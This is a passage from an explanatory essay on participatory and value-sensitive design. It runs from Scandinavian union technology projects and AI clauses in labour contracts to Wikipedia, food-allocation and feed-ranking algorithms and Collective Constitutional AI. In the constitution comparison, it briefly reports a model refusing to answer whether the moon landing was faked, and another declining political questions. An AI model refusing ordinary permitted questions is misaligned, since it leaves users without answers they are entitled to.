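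Management officially accepted and appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. In practice, the repair workers did the design. They proposed that everyone should learn every task, from taking an engine apart to the final installation, and that teams should plan their own work. In May 1978 the union used its experience to draw up demands for future projects. It wanted management to negotiate a project's aims before the project started, and not to use the results to measure individuals or groups. It also wanted to be able to run a parallel investigation, with the company counting the cost as part of its investment.

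This is the best example of the approach working as intended. The union representatives on management's teams had achieved little in two years, while the separate group got the system halted. Its long-term effect is less certain. The DEMOS researchers did not evaluate it, but Ehn quotes a 1988 report from a later project at the railway, which credits the union's outlook, the agreement on computer systems and a real dialogue with management. The report also notes that the shop's new managing director largely shared the union's views on efficiency. He might have run the shop in much the same way without DEMOS.

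### Sweden's Codetermination Act

The Swedish parliament passed the Codetermination Act in 1976, which took effect in January 1977. Prime Minister Olof Palme called it the greatest reform of Swedish society since universal suffrage. According to Ehn, the Act required an employer to negotiate with the local union before making "major changes" in production, and the union could open negotiations on any production issue. The union had a right to see the documents management relied on in negotiations, and to receive continuous information about production and the firm's finances.

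If the two sides could not agree, however, the employer decided. Employers could also dispute whether a new system was a "major change", or whether they had to disclose early plans. A union could gain more by signing a codetermination agreement, because the union's interpretation of a disputed point then held until the two sides settled the dispute, so it could delay a decision. But the public sector had no central agreement until 1978, and private industry had none until 1982. According to Ehn, the unions' campaign had largely lost its force by then, and many members were disappointed because they had expected the Act to be the decisive step towards democracy at work.

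### UTOPIA's field trial

UTOPIA tried to give unions a wider choice of machines to bargain over. Its trial outside the laboratory showed how much a better design could achieve without an agreement on how to use it.

UTOPIA never included building a production system, but in 1982 the state-owned Swedish publisher Liber offered to test many of the project's ideas in practice. Liber was the main contractor in a $10 million project to develop TIPS, a system for processing newspaper text and images together. Under the agreement, UTOPIA's members would help install the first TIPS system, at the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet. They would also help define how work there was organised around it and recommend training for the staff.

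Kraft and Bansler report that Aftonbladet's management refused to cooperate or to adopt the new work organisation, and that the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The newspaper still bought the technology, but the new work organisation had to be abandoned.

Part of the system UTOPIA helped design ran in a newspaper, but the complete commercial product never appeared. Accounts of what happened seem to conflict. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that UTOPIA's concrete result was a requirements specification and that the application "was never used", while Bødker and colleagues recall studying a pilot installation in real production at Aftonbladet. They are probably describing different things. UTOPIA supplied the specification, design methods and advice, and Liber built the pilot system largely from that specification. The Aftonbladet pilot was of the image system. Ehn adds that several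 newspapers tried TIPS, but that Liber ran short of capital before finishing a product for the market and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing.

Ehn blames UTOPIA's failures on the limited resources of small countries, not on the model. Limited resources explain why the product never reached the market, but Liber's finances had nothing to do with the refusal at Aftonbladet. Conditions at Aftonbladet were also unusually good. The state owned the supplier, public bodies had paid for most of the research, and Lundin describes the newspaper as Social Democratic. If management rejected a union-designed way of working even there, it would probably have done worse at an ordinary firm.

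The journalists' opposition is a different kind of problem because they were workers too. A page make-up system changes who does what at a newspaper, and Ehn describes a clash of professional interests between graphic workers and journalists. He thought a lack of cooperation between unions might ultimately matter more than the technology, the owners or the suppliers.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig go further and argue that UTOPIA served one craft at the expense of others. Their example is the typists, mostly women, who keyed in text that journalists had written on typewriters. These jobs would disappear once journalists wrote on computers. Two researchers had discussed how the typists might take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of these discussions in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. The criticism seems fair. A union is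 accountable to its own members, so a design process that relies on one union needs some other way to include the people it doesn't represent. Designers using VSD would at least have listed the typists as indirect stakeholders.

### Did the approach change Scandinavian workplaces?

Kraft, an American sociologist, and Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, concluded in 1992 that the approach had had no major effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They thought that Americans in particular had mistaken a few projects as typical of the whole region. They gave several reasons for the limited effect, most of which concern the industrial relations system that had made the projects possible.

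Workers had a right to discuss new technology but little power to stop it. Denmark's national agreement required employers to notify employees of a planned change and hear their response, but employers could then go ahead. Unions could not strike while a collective agreement was in force, so they usually lacked their main means of pressure when a new machine arrived.

National unions influenced employers informally, through joint committees and close working relationships built up over decades. A local study group that challenged management's plans could upset those relationships, and Kraft and Bansler argue that this made national officials suspicious of the approach. Many shop stewards and members also preferred cooperation to confrontation, because they usually got on well with their managers.

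Danish researchers whom Kraft and Bansler cite had found more practical obstacles. Local unions rarely had enough time or knowledge, and the work often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Employees joined the process after management had made the important decisions, and some unions cared more about recruiting each other's members than about influencing the technology. In four Danish case studies, local unions mostly tried to stop or delay a system instead of proposing another.

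These findings agree, but they come from reviews and case studies, many of them Danish. Nobody in this debate had surveyed a large number of workplaces with and without union study groups. The evidence that the approach did not spread widely is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its effect where it was used. Judging by Örebro, that effect could be considerable.

Morten Kyng, a member of both DUE and UTOPIA, published a reply, *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). His critics, Bansler and Kraft, answered in the same journal with *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994). By their account, Kyng objected that they had misrepresented the researchers and that the approach had developed since its early days. He also maintained that its supporters had always known its limits. As proof, he quoted a text he and Ehn published in 1987, which admits that a local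 union "cannot really compete with management" in resources.

Bansler and Kraft were not persuaded. They pointed out that the same passage begins by calling the strategy "workable and most useful", and that their own assessment relied heavily on Danish research. They agreed that the approach had changed, but saw the change as a retreat from questions of power to design methods and user interfaces. They wrote that giving a few privileged workers better tools was worthwhile but did little to settle how fast people had to work or whether they would have jobs.

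They did concede one mistake. In 1992 they had written that national unions and employers' federations funded the early projects, then cut the money when they saw that the projects challenged their own system. In fact the money had come from governments. As evidence they quoted an interview in which Kyng described how a Danish project got its grant. The public council responsible was reluctant to fund work with unions, but gave way after people from the union federation told it unofficially that its membership would otherwise change. The correction removes one of their arguments that the federations were hostile, and it shows how much the projects depended on allies in government, which few unions elsewhere could count on.

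On the main question, Kyng's later writing comes close to his critics' view. In 2018 he and Susanne Bødker wrote that UTOPIA had failed to get a viable alternative to mainstream systems into use, so local choices "continued to be very limited". They also wrote that unions had come to treat computers as "business as usual", like wages and working hours, and paid little attention to alternatives.

### What the graphic workers' jobs can show

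Lundin cites more favourable evidence from an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. He links this to union strategy, saying that British and American unions generally resisted the new technology while Nordic unions tried to shape it.

The comparison shows that computers did not have to destroy the occupation as quickly as they did in Britain and the United States. Similar machines could have different results for workers in different countries, which counts against the idea that the technology alone determined those results.

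This comparison can't show that UTOPIA, or the collective resource approach in general, saved anyone's job. Lundin gives no figures, and UTOPIA's system never reached the market. Sweden also differed from Britain and the United States in many other ways, including stronger unions, more labour law and a government that had long tried to find new work for people who lost their jobs to machines, any of which could have slowed the decline. A more informative comparison would be between Swedish newspapers whose local unions had studied and bargained over the new systems and those whose unions had not.

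### A return to larger issues

Bødker and Kyng name one important exception to the unions' loss of interest in alternatives. TCO, the Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, began certifying computer screens that met its standards. Manufacturers wanted the label because it helped them sell. Bødker and colleagues reported in 2000 that more than 100 million people worldwide had labelled computers or screens, and that most of them did not know a Swedish union organisation was responsible for the label.

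Labelling reached far more workers than any study group, and it worked in offices that had no union. An engineer anywhere could build to the published standard. But a label suits properties that a laboratory can test before a product is sold, so it could not have settled whether typographers or journalists laid out the pages at Aftonbladet.

In 2018 Bødker and Kyng called for PD to take on "big issues" again, naming Facebook, Uber and the online piecework platform Mechanical Turk as examples of technology that put people under pressure. They complained that most projects aimed at products users would like, with low technical ambitions and little thought for what happened after the researchers left. They also repeated the older complaint that researchers had reduced politics to ethics. They wanted researchers to act as activists, form alliances with the groups they worked with, deploy working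 prototypes and plan from the start for larger-scale use.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy requires a partner with some power, and Bødker had already written in 1996 that unions were no longer the natural ally. Her own project with the Danish labour inspection service relied on the trust of both managers and staff. It ran into trouble when a new manager arrived who didn't share that trust, whereas an agreement with a union would at least have stayed in force after the change of manager.

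### Bargaining over AI

AI has since given some unions a reason to bargain about technology again. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over the use of AI. Under the contract the Writers Guild of America won, writers may use AI if the company consents, but studios may not require them to. Studios must tell a writer if any material they hand over came from AI. They also may not count a program's output as literary material, which protects writers' credits and pay. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

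The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year. Its contract requires consent and payment when a studio makes or uses a digital replica of a performer. If a studio wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Like the Norwegian data agreements, these contracts regulate the use of technology the workers had no part in designing. They go further in some respects, since a writer can refuse to use AI and an actor can refuse a replica, whereas a Norwegian shop steward had a right to information and a hearing. The unions got these terms by stopping production when their contracts ended and they were free to strike.

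Kraft and Bansler had thought the collective resource approach unlikely to work in the United States because so few workers there belonged to unions. Hollywood fits their reasoning, because film and television are among the few American industries where unions cover most of the skilled workforce. An office worker whose employer introduces the same software usually has no such contract. The Hollywood contracts also had end dates, 1 May 2026 for the writers and 30 June 2026 for the actors, so clauses like these last only as long as a union can defend them in the next round of bargaining.

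German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, have rights that do not expire with a contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides, whereas under the Swedish Act the employer could decide alone. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The union at Örebro had asked for something very similar in 1978.

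These rights also have gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The council wanted a say over how AI changed the work, but its strongest right concerned surveillance. That right did not apply because staff used ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did.

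The effects of these arrangements are hard to measure. The Hollywood contracts cover nearly all the major studios, so there is no similar group of writers without the clauses to compare against, and demand for scripts also rises and falls for other reasons. Comparison is easier in Germany, where some firms have works councils and others don't. A researcher could compare which AI systems the two kinds of firm introduce and what happens to people's jobs and pay afterwards. But larger firms are more likely both to have a council and to adopt AI, so the comparison would have to be between firms of similar size in the same industry.

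## Building stakeholders' values into a working algorithm

Unions and works councils usually bargain over AI systems that others have designed. In a few projects, the people affected have helped to decide how an algorithm makes its choices. This requires more precision than most design work. A charity can tell its staff to share food fairly and leave the details to them, but anyone writing a program to rank food pantries has to specify how many extra miles are worth driving to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

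### Recruiting editors for Wikipedia

WikiProjects are groups of volunteers who work together on Wikipedia's coverage of a subject, such as military history or medicine. Their number peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that recommended new members to the projects' organisers. The researchers had reason to be careful, because automated tools that reversed bad edits had also driven away well-meaning newcomers, despite a Wikipedia policy against "biting" them.

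Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and find out what they value.
2. Choose suitable algorithms and build prototypes.
3. Work out how to test the prototypes in ways the community accepts.
4. Deploy them, collect feedback and revise.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithms, whether the algorithms are accurate, and how they affect the community.

*Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes this process as a combination of VSD's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

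The team identified three stakeholders: newcomers, organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. It posted questions for organisers on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. It relied on earlier research for the other two stakeholders. The team found two trade-offs. Organisers preferred recruits with some experience, but Wikipedia was losing inexperienced editors and needed to keep them. Some organisers also thought that interest in the subject was the best sign of a good recruit, but a study of 15 years of data had found that newcomers with personal ties to existing members did well too.

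Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

The team then did something close to value dams and flows. It dropped full automation, which some organisers strongly opposed. Where people wanted different things, it ran several versions side by side. It ranked experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits) separately from inexperienced ones (5 to 99), because the experienced ones might otherwise have crowded out the rest. It also wrote four matching algorithms:

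- The rule-based algorithm counted a person's recent edits to the project's articles.
- The category-based algorithm compared the broad topics a person edited with the project's topics.
- The bonds-based algorithm counted how often a person had written on the discussion pages of current members.
- The co-edit-based algorithm looked for people who had edited the same articles as current members.

The organisers received four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first batch, they pointed out that some candidates had a record of vandalism, so the team added a filter. The organisers also found the bonds-based and category-based algorithms confusing. The team withdrew both, and later restored the category-based one with a new explanation.

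Sixteen organisers, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited similar shares of experienced and inexperienced newcomers (34% and 32%), so the separate rankings seem to have worked.

The organisers' preferences decided the trade-off over what makes a good recruit. On a five-point scale, they rated candidates from the rule-based algorithm 3.24 on average and invited 47% of them, compared with 2.33 and 22% for the bonds-based algorithm. These figures reflect the organisers' preferences and don't show who would have gained most from joining. Newcomers might have cared more about already knowing somebody in the project, but the team had not surveyed them at the design stage, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

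Experienced newcomers whom organisers invited became significantly more active in the projects than a baseline group. Zhu and colleagues do not list a similar gain among their main findings for inexperienced newcomers, whom Wikipedia had more trouble keeping. Part of the experienced newcomers' gain may come from the organisers' skill at spotting keen people, since organisers rarely invited anyone they had rated poorly.

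Later work on Wikipedia focused on the method's first step. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) reports interviews with stakeholders in ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of edits. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) explicitly carries out the first step to find out which articles the encyclopedia should treat as most important. Interviews are probably the easiest part of the method to repeat, because they don't require anyone to change a working system.

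### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Staff dispatchers decided which organisation got each donation. On a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations, and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

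The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short but favours wealthier areas, where many donors are. Sending it where need is greatest can mean longer drives, which may make volunteers harder to find. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the charity's stakeholders to decide how to balance these aims. They started with 23 participants, drawn from staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year.

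Each participant first answered a series of questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The two differed in features such as their distance from the donor, the local poverty rate, and how recently they had received food. From these choices, software estimated how much weight the participant gave to each feature. The resulting model scores a recipient as

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

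where each x is one of the recipient's features and each β is the weight that this participant gives it. The model treats people's answers as partly random, so it can allow for an occasional inconsistent choice. Participants could also set the weights directly. They then compared the two models, looked at decisions each would have made, and kept the one they thought represented them better.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes an earlier version of the approach, mentions hundreds of possible recipients and a few dozen voters. The Borda rule, a simple voting method, then combines the rankings. With m options, each voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Lee and colleagues chose this rule partly because it is robust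 to errors in the estimates of people's preferences. The dispatcher sees the recommended recipients, with their points and their average rank within each stakeholder group, and makes the final decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a volunteer, a charity worker and a dispatcher each vote on three recipients through a model that scores them. All three models add one point for each percentage point of local poverty. For each mile of driving, the volunteer's model subtracts 8 points, the charity worker's subtracts 1 and the dispatcher's subtracts 2.

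| Recipient | Distance | Poverty rate | Volunteer's score | Charity worker's score | Dispatcher's score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 2 miles | 10% | −6 (1st) | 8 (3rd) | 6 (3rd) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Food pantry | 5 miles | 30% | −10 (2nd) | 25 (2nd) | 20 (1st) | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| After-school club | 12 miles | 40% | −56 (3rd) | 28 (1st) | 16 (2nd) | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The pantry wins, although only the dispatcher's model ranks it first. If only first choices had counted, there would have been a three-way tie. The points reflect the order of the options but not how strongly anyone feels about them. The volunteer's model scores the club far below the pantry, but the club gets the same number of points as it would if the scores were close. The result also depends on who votes. If two more charity workers with the same weights took part, the club would win by 7 points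 to 6.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on past donations. They defined equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need, and efficiency by how far each donation travelled. The algorithm's decisions were more equitable than the dispatchers' and no less efficient. Participants trusted the algorithm and thought it fair. Building the models also helped show that the charity's staff were deciding inconsistently.

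This shows that a vote among such models can produce sensible allocations, but not that participation caused the improvement, because an engineer working alone might have done as well by giving some weight to poverty. A test on past donations also can't show whether volunteers would have agreed to the new drives. The people who ate the food had no vote; staff at the recipient organisations represented them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

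It is unclear whether 412 Food Rescue later used the algorithm in its daily work, but other researchers have noticed it. *Automating Food Drop* (2024), about another automated system for allocating food, cites WeBuildAI. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for governing AI systems assembled from many people's models.

### Turning an attitude scale into a ranking score

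A social media platform can't hold a year of sessions with each of its users. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) starts instead with hostility between supporters of the two main American parties, which social scientists already knew how to measure. An objective function is the quantity an algorithm is designed to increase or reduce, which for most feeds is engagement, such as clicks and likes. Jia and colleagues wanted a feed that also took account of this hostility.

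They used a scale of anti-democratic attitudes from political science, which other researchers had recently used in a study of 32,059 people. Its eight parts are dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of political facts.

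The scale measures people's attitudes, but a feed has to rank posts, so the team rated how much each post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (no sign of it) to 3 (strong signs). They added the eight ratings to give each post a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook and agreed closely, scoring 0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The team then gave the same coding scheme to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. On 200 posts held back for testing, the correlation between its ranking and the human one was 0.75.

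People can dispute this translation, as they can any step down a value hierarchy. Under the instructions for "support for undemocratic practices", a post gets a 2 if it contains partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if it supports no undemocratic practice. An angry but accurate post about a politician who ignored a court ruling could therefore score worse than a calm one. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed no better than chance on this part of the scale, although doing better was hard because the humans had given 99% of the posts the lowest rating. A newer model might follow the instructions more faithfully, but they would still penalise angry posts.

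In March 2023 the team randomly divided 1,380 American partisans into seven groups. Six groups saw a mock feed of 60 political posts, arranged or edited differently for each group, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving the high-scoring posts to the bottom reduced hostility by about 5 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a feed ranked by engagement. Replacing those posts with others had a slightly smaller effect. Hiding the high-scoring posts behind warnings did not clearly reduce hostility, and made participants more likely to see a threat to free speech. In a second experiment in June, with 558 people, the team ranked posts by GPT-4's scores and found an effect of the same size, a quarter of a standard deviation.

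But a chronological feed also reduced hostility by about 5 points compared with the engagement feed, so the new score had no measurable advantage over sorting posts by date. People who saw no feed were the least hostile on average. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, which is arguably a more serious threat to democracy than hostility.

### Reranking real feeds

Participants in these experiments spent an average of about five to seven minutes on an artificial feed that contained only political content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; journal version 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the idea on people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter.

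Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then reranked it for seven. Two parallel experiments each had a control group that kept X's own ranking. In one, which 727 people completed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Recruitment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024, during the American presidential campaign.

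People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) while reading, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards. The changes to the feed had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

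This is much better evidence than the mock feeds provided. The researchers assigned people at random, the posts came from real feeds, and 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, the effects are small, and the confidence intervals come close to zero. Describing the change as "three years" makes it sound larger than two degrees out of 100. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least some politics in their feeds.

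The experiment didn't include a chronological feed, which had worked just as well in the mock version. However, Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election in which a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. These results suggest that ranking posts by a hostility score can affect polarisation in a way that sorting by date doesn't, but the platforms and years differ too much to be sure.

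### What the three kinds of project needed

Researchers could reach the people involved in Wikipedia's projects and the food charity through a discussion page or an email list. The users of X are not organised in this way, and Jia and colleagues took their value from political science instead. They call this approach "top-down" and suggest that participatory processes could supply a wider range of values in future. Most users might well choose a less hostile feed if asked, but some think their anger at the other party is justified, and they would have no reason to accept a score that hides it just because the score comes from a respected scale.

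Each value also had to be turned into something a program could count, such as recent edits, miles driven or signs of hostility in a post, which leaves out some of what people care about. Lee and colleagues kept the factors that participants mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Their models cannot account for how kindly a pantry treats its visitors, for example.

The researchers also needed access to a working system. 412 Food Rescue was a partner in the project. Wikipedia let outsiders add a tool, but its community can withdraw editing rights from researchers who disrupt it. That gave Zhu and colleagues a strong reason to publish their plans early and recruit only volunteers. Piccardi's team worked without access to X's ranking system by using a browser extension, which ran only in two desktop browsers and added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The team couldn't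 search everything on the platform, so to add hostile posts to a participant's feed, it had to take them from other participants' feeds.

A browser extension could let individuals choose their own ranking, but only the company can change the feed for everyone. The experiment also showed that the same score can be used to make people more hostile, so users have good reason to care who controls it.

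Scoring posts is probably the easiest of these methods for outsiders to reuse. The team published its full instructions for GPT-4, so anyone can run them on the same posts and compare the results. The field experiment on X reused the method with a simpler scoring rule, but three of the five researchers who devised the method also worked on the experiment, so it doesn't show that outsiders will use the method.

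### How much authority participants usually get

WeBuildAI's participants had an unusual amount of influence. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. They recorded what participants had been able to influence:

| What participants could influence | Projects out of 80 |
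|---|---|
| The user interface, including how the system explains its outputs | 80 |
| The model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. Each paper had to describe the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have qualified. This requirement doesn't explain the low figures for the model and the purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects worked with the same people more than once, and three kept community members involved from beginning to end.

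The interviewees mostly wanted to do more but lacked time and money, or had to meet targets set by their managers. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token consultation can take the place of a real one. They seem right when a company uses the consultation to claim public support. Two hours spent learning that a button confuses people is still worthwhile, provided nobody claims that it gave those people a share in the decision.

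They are also wary of trained models that vote on people's behalf, since such a model reflects each person's views on the day they trained it. An interviewee who had worked on a system for allocating resources found that many participants' priorities had changed by the time they finished answering the questions. The interviewee still defended the approach because people can't vote 100 times a day.

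Both points are fair. A charity could deal with much of the problem by showing people how their models had recently voted and letting them retrain the models every few months. But participants would still be voting only on the question the charity had put to them, which in Pittsburgh was who should get each donation. The charity had its own reasons for wanting an algorithm.

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports that most projects still consult people briefly or at a single stage, while experts define the problem and control deployment. This finding is based on studies from 2018 to 2022, so it is weak evidence of whether practice has changed since the earlier review. The paper proposes giving communities a veto and a share in decisions at every stage, with a budget for costs such as childcare and travel. The plan draws on workshops with 20 researchers, industry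 practitioners and civil-society advocates, and is still only a proposal.

The systems in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* combine models from many contributors, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves rather than sharing control with those contributors. They state that their work "does not implement collective governance".

Participants had more authority in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), which describes a method for dividing public funding between projects. Before the funding algorithm ran, a committee of citizens helped set parameters that affected which projects got money. Afterwards, each participant received a "voting receipt" showing how the algorithm had spent their virtual budget, so even people who disliked the outcome could see what their own vote had done.

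People outside the design process have also stopped algorithms. Lee and colleagues recall that Boston planned to use software to set school starting times, partly to reduce racial disparities, but dropped it after the community objected. *Keeping Community in the Loop* mentions another algorithm, known as "Cradle to Prison", which ended after a public outcry over concerns including bias against children of colour. None of the 80 projects had offered their participants this option of doing without the algorithm.

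## Using public input to set how a general-purpose model behaves

The participants in WeBuildAI knew that their algorithm would be used only to allocate donated food. A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT has no fixed task. It can draft a tenant's complaint and the landlord's reply, explain a diagnosis, or discuss an election. Such models now have more than a billion users.

This makes the earlier steps much harder. A team can't list stakeholders by role when the roles include most of what people do, or build a mock-up of the work when there is no particular work. Users can adjust a model's tone, but the same defaults and firm limits have to serve both the tenant and the landlord. Developers write many of these rules down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Both companies have tried asking the public what the rules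 should be.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, replaces some human ratings with AI judgments based on written principles. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people can read and debate such principles more easily than the opaque choices of individual raters.

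In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried the method with principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a process with seven steps:

1. **Sample the public.** The team recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. It screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
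2. **Collect statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The team supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to cast about 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.
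3. **Group the opinions.** Software sorted participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
4. **Select statements.** The team kept those that had strong support in both groups.
5. **Write principles.** Researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
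6. **Train the models.** Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own "standard" one, keeping everything else the same.
7. **Compare them.** The team tested both models for ability, bias, political opinions, helpfulness and harmlessness.

In step 4, the team gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

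If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about three quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38. The team would have dropped it because the cut-off was about 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this, because the smaller group could block a statement that most participants wanted. But it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to detect as a group. Deaf people, for example, might be split between the two groups and unable to block anything. A statement with 86% support in each group would pass even if the other 14% strongly objected, whereas value dams and flows would block it.

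The team, not the voters, set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the experiment fairer, since a much longer or shorter document might have affected the training. But the length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

### What the public's constitution changed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what a model should avoid.

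| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ), nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model's advantage was comparatively large for disability, which fits its constitution. The two models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, which was only just statistically significant. The paper labels that scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

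The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But on political questions, the public model was more likely to decline to give an opinion. Neither model leaned further towards one side than the other, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group. The representative sample of Americans whose input shaped the public model had asked for an impartial assistant, not one that shared their opinions, so this difference isn't a failure.

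The comparison is better evidence than most VSD projects provide, since the two models had the same data, settings and amount of training. It shows that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the public had to write the new constitution, because Anthropic's staff could have thought of a principle on disability themselves.

Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. Participants did not say what should happen when two principles conflict. For example, they wanted answers to be both friendly and objective, which did not settle how the model should respond to someone with a bad business plan.

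An outsider could repeat the selection of statements, because the team published the anonymised votes and its code. Repeating the whole experiment would also require a model to train, and a different sample of Americans might write different statements.

The clearest effect on a released model was small. When Anthropic introduced the Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported adding one principle to their constitution, on respect for disability rights, and credited the public-input research. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which it treats as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave. It published the document partly to let people give useful feedback. Giving feedback is a weaker form of participation than the 2023 experiment, in which members of the public wrote most of the statements.

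### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of proposing rules. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required them all to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

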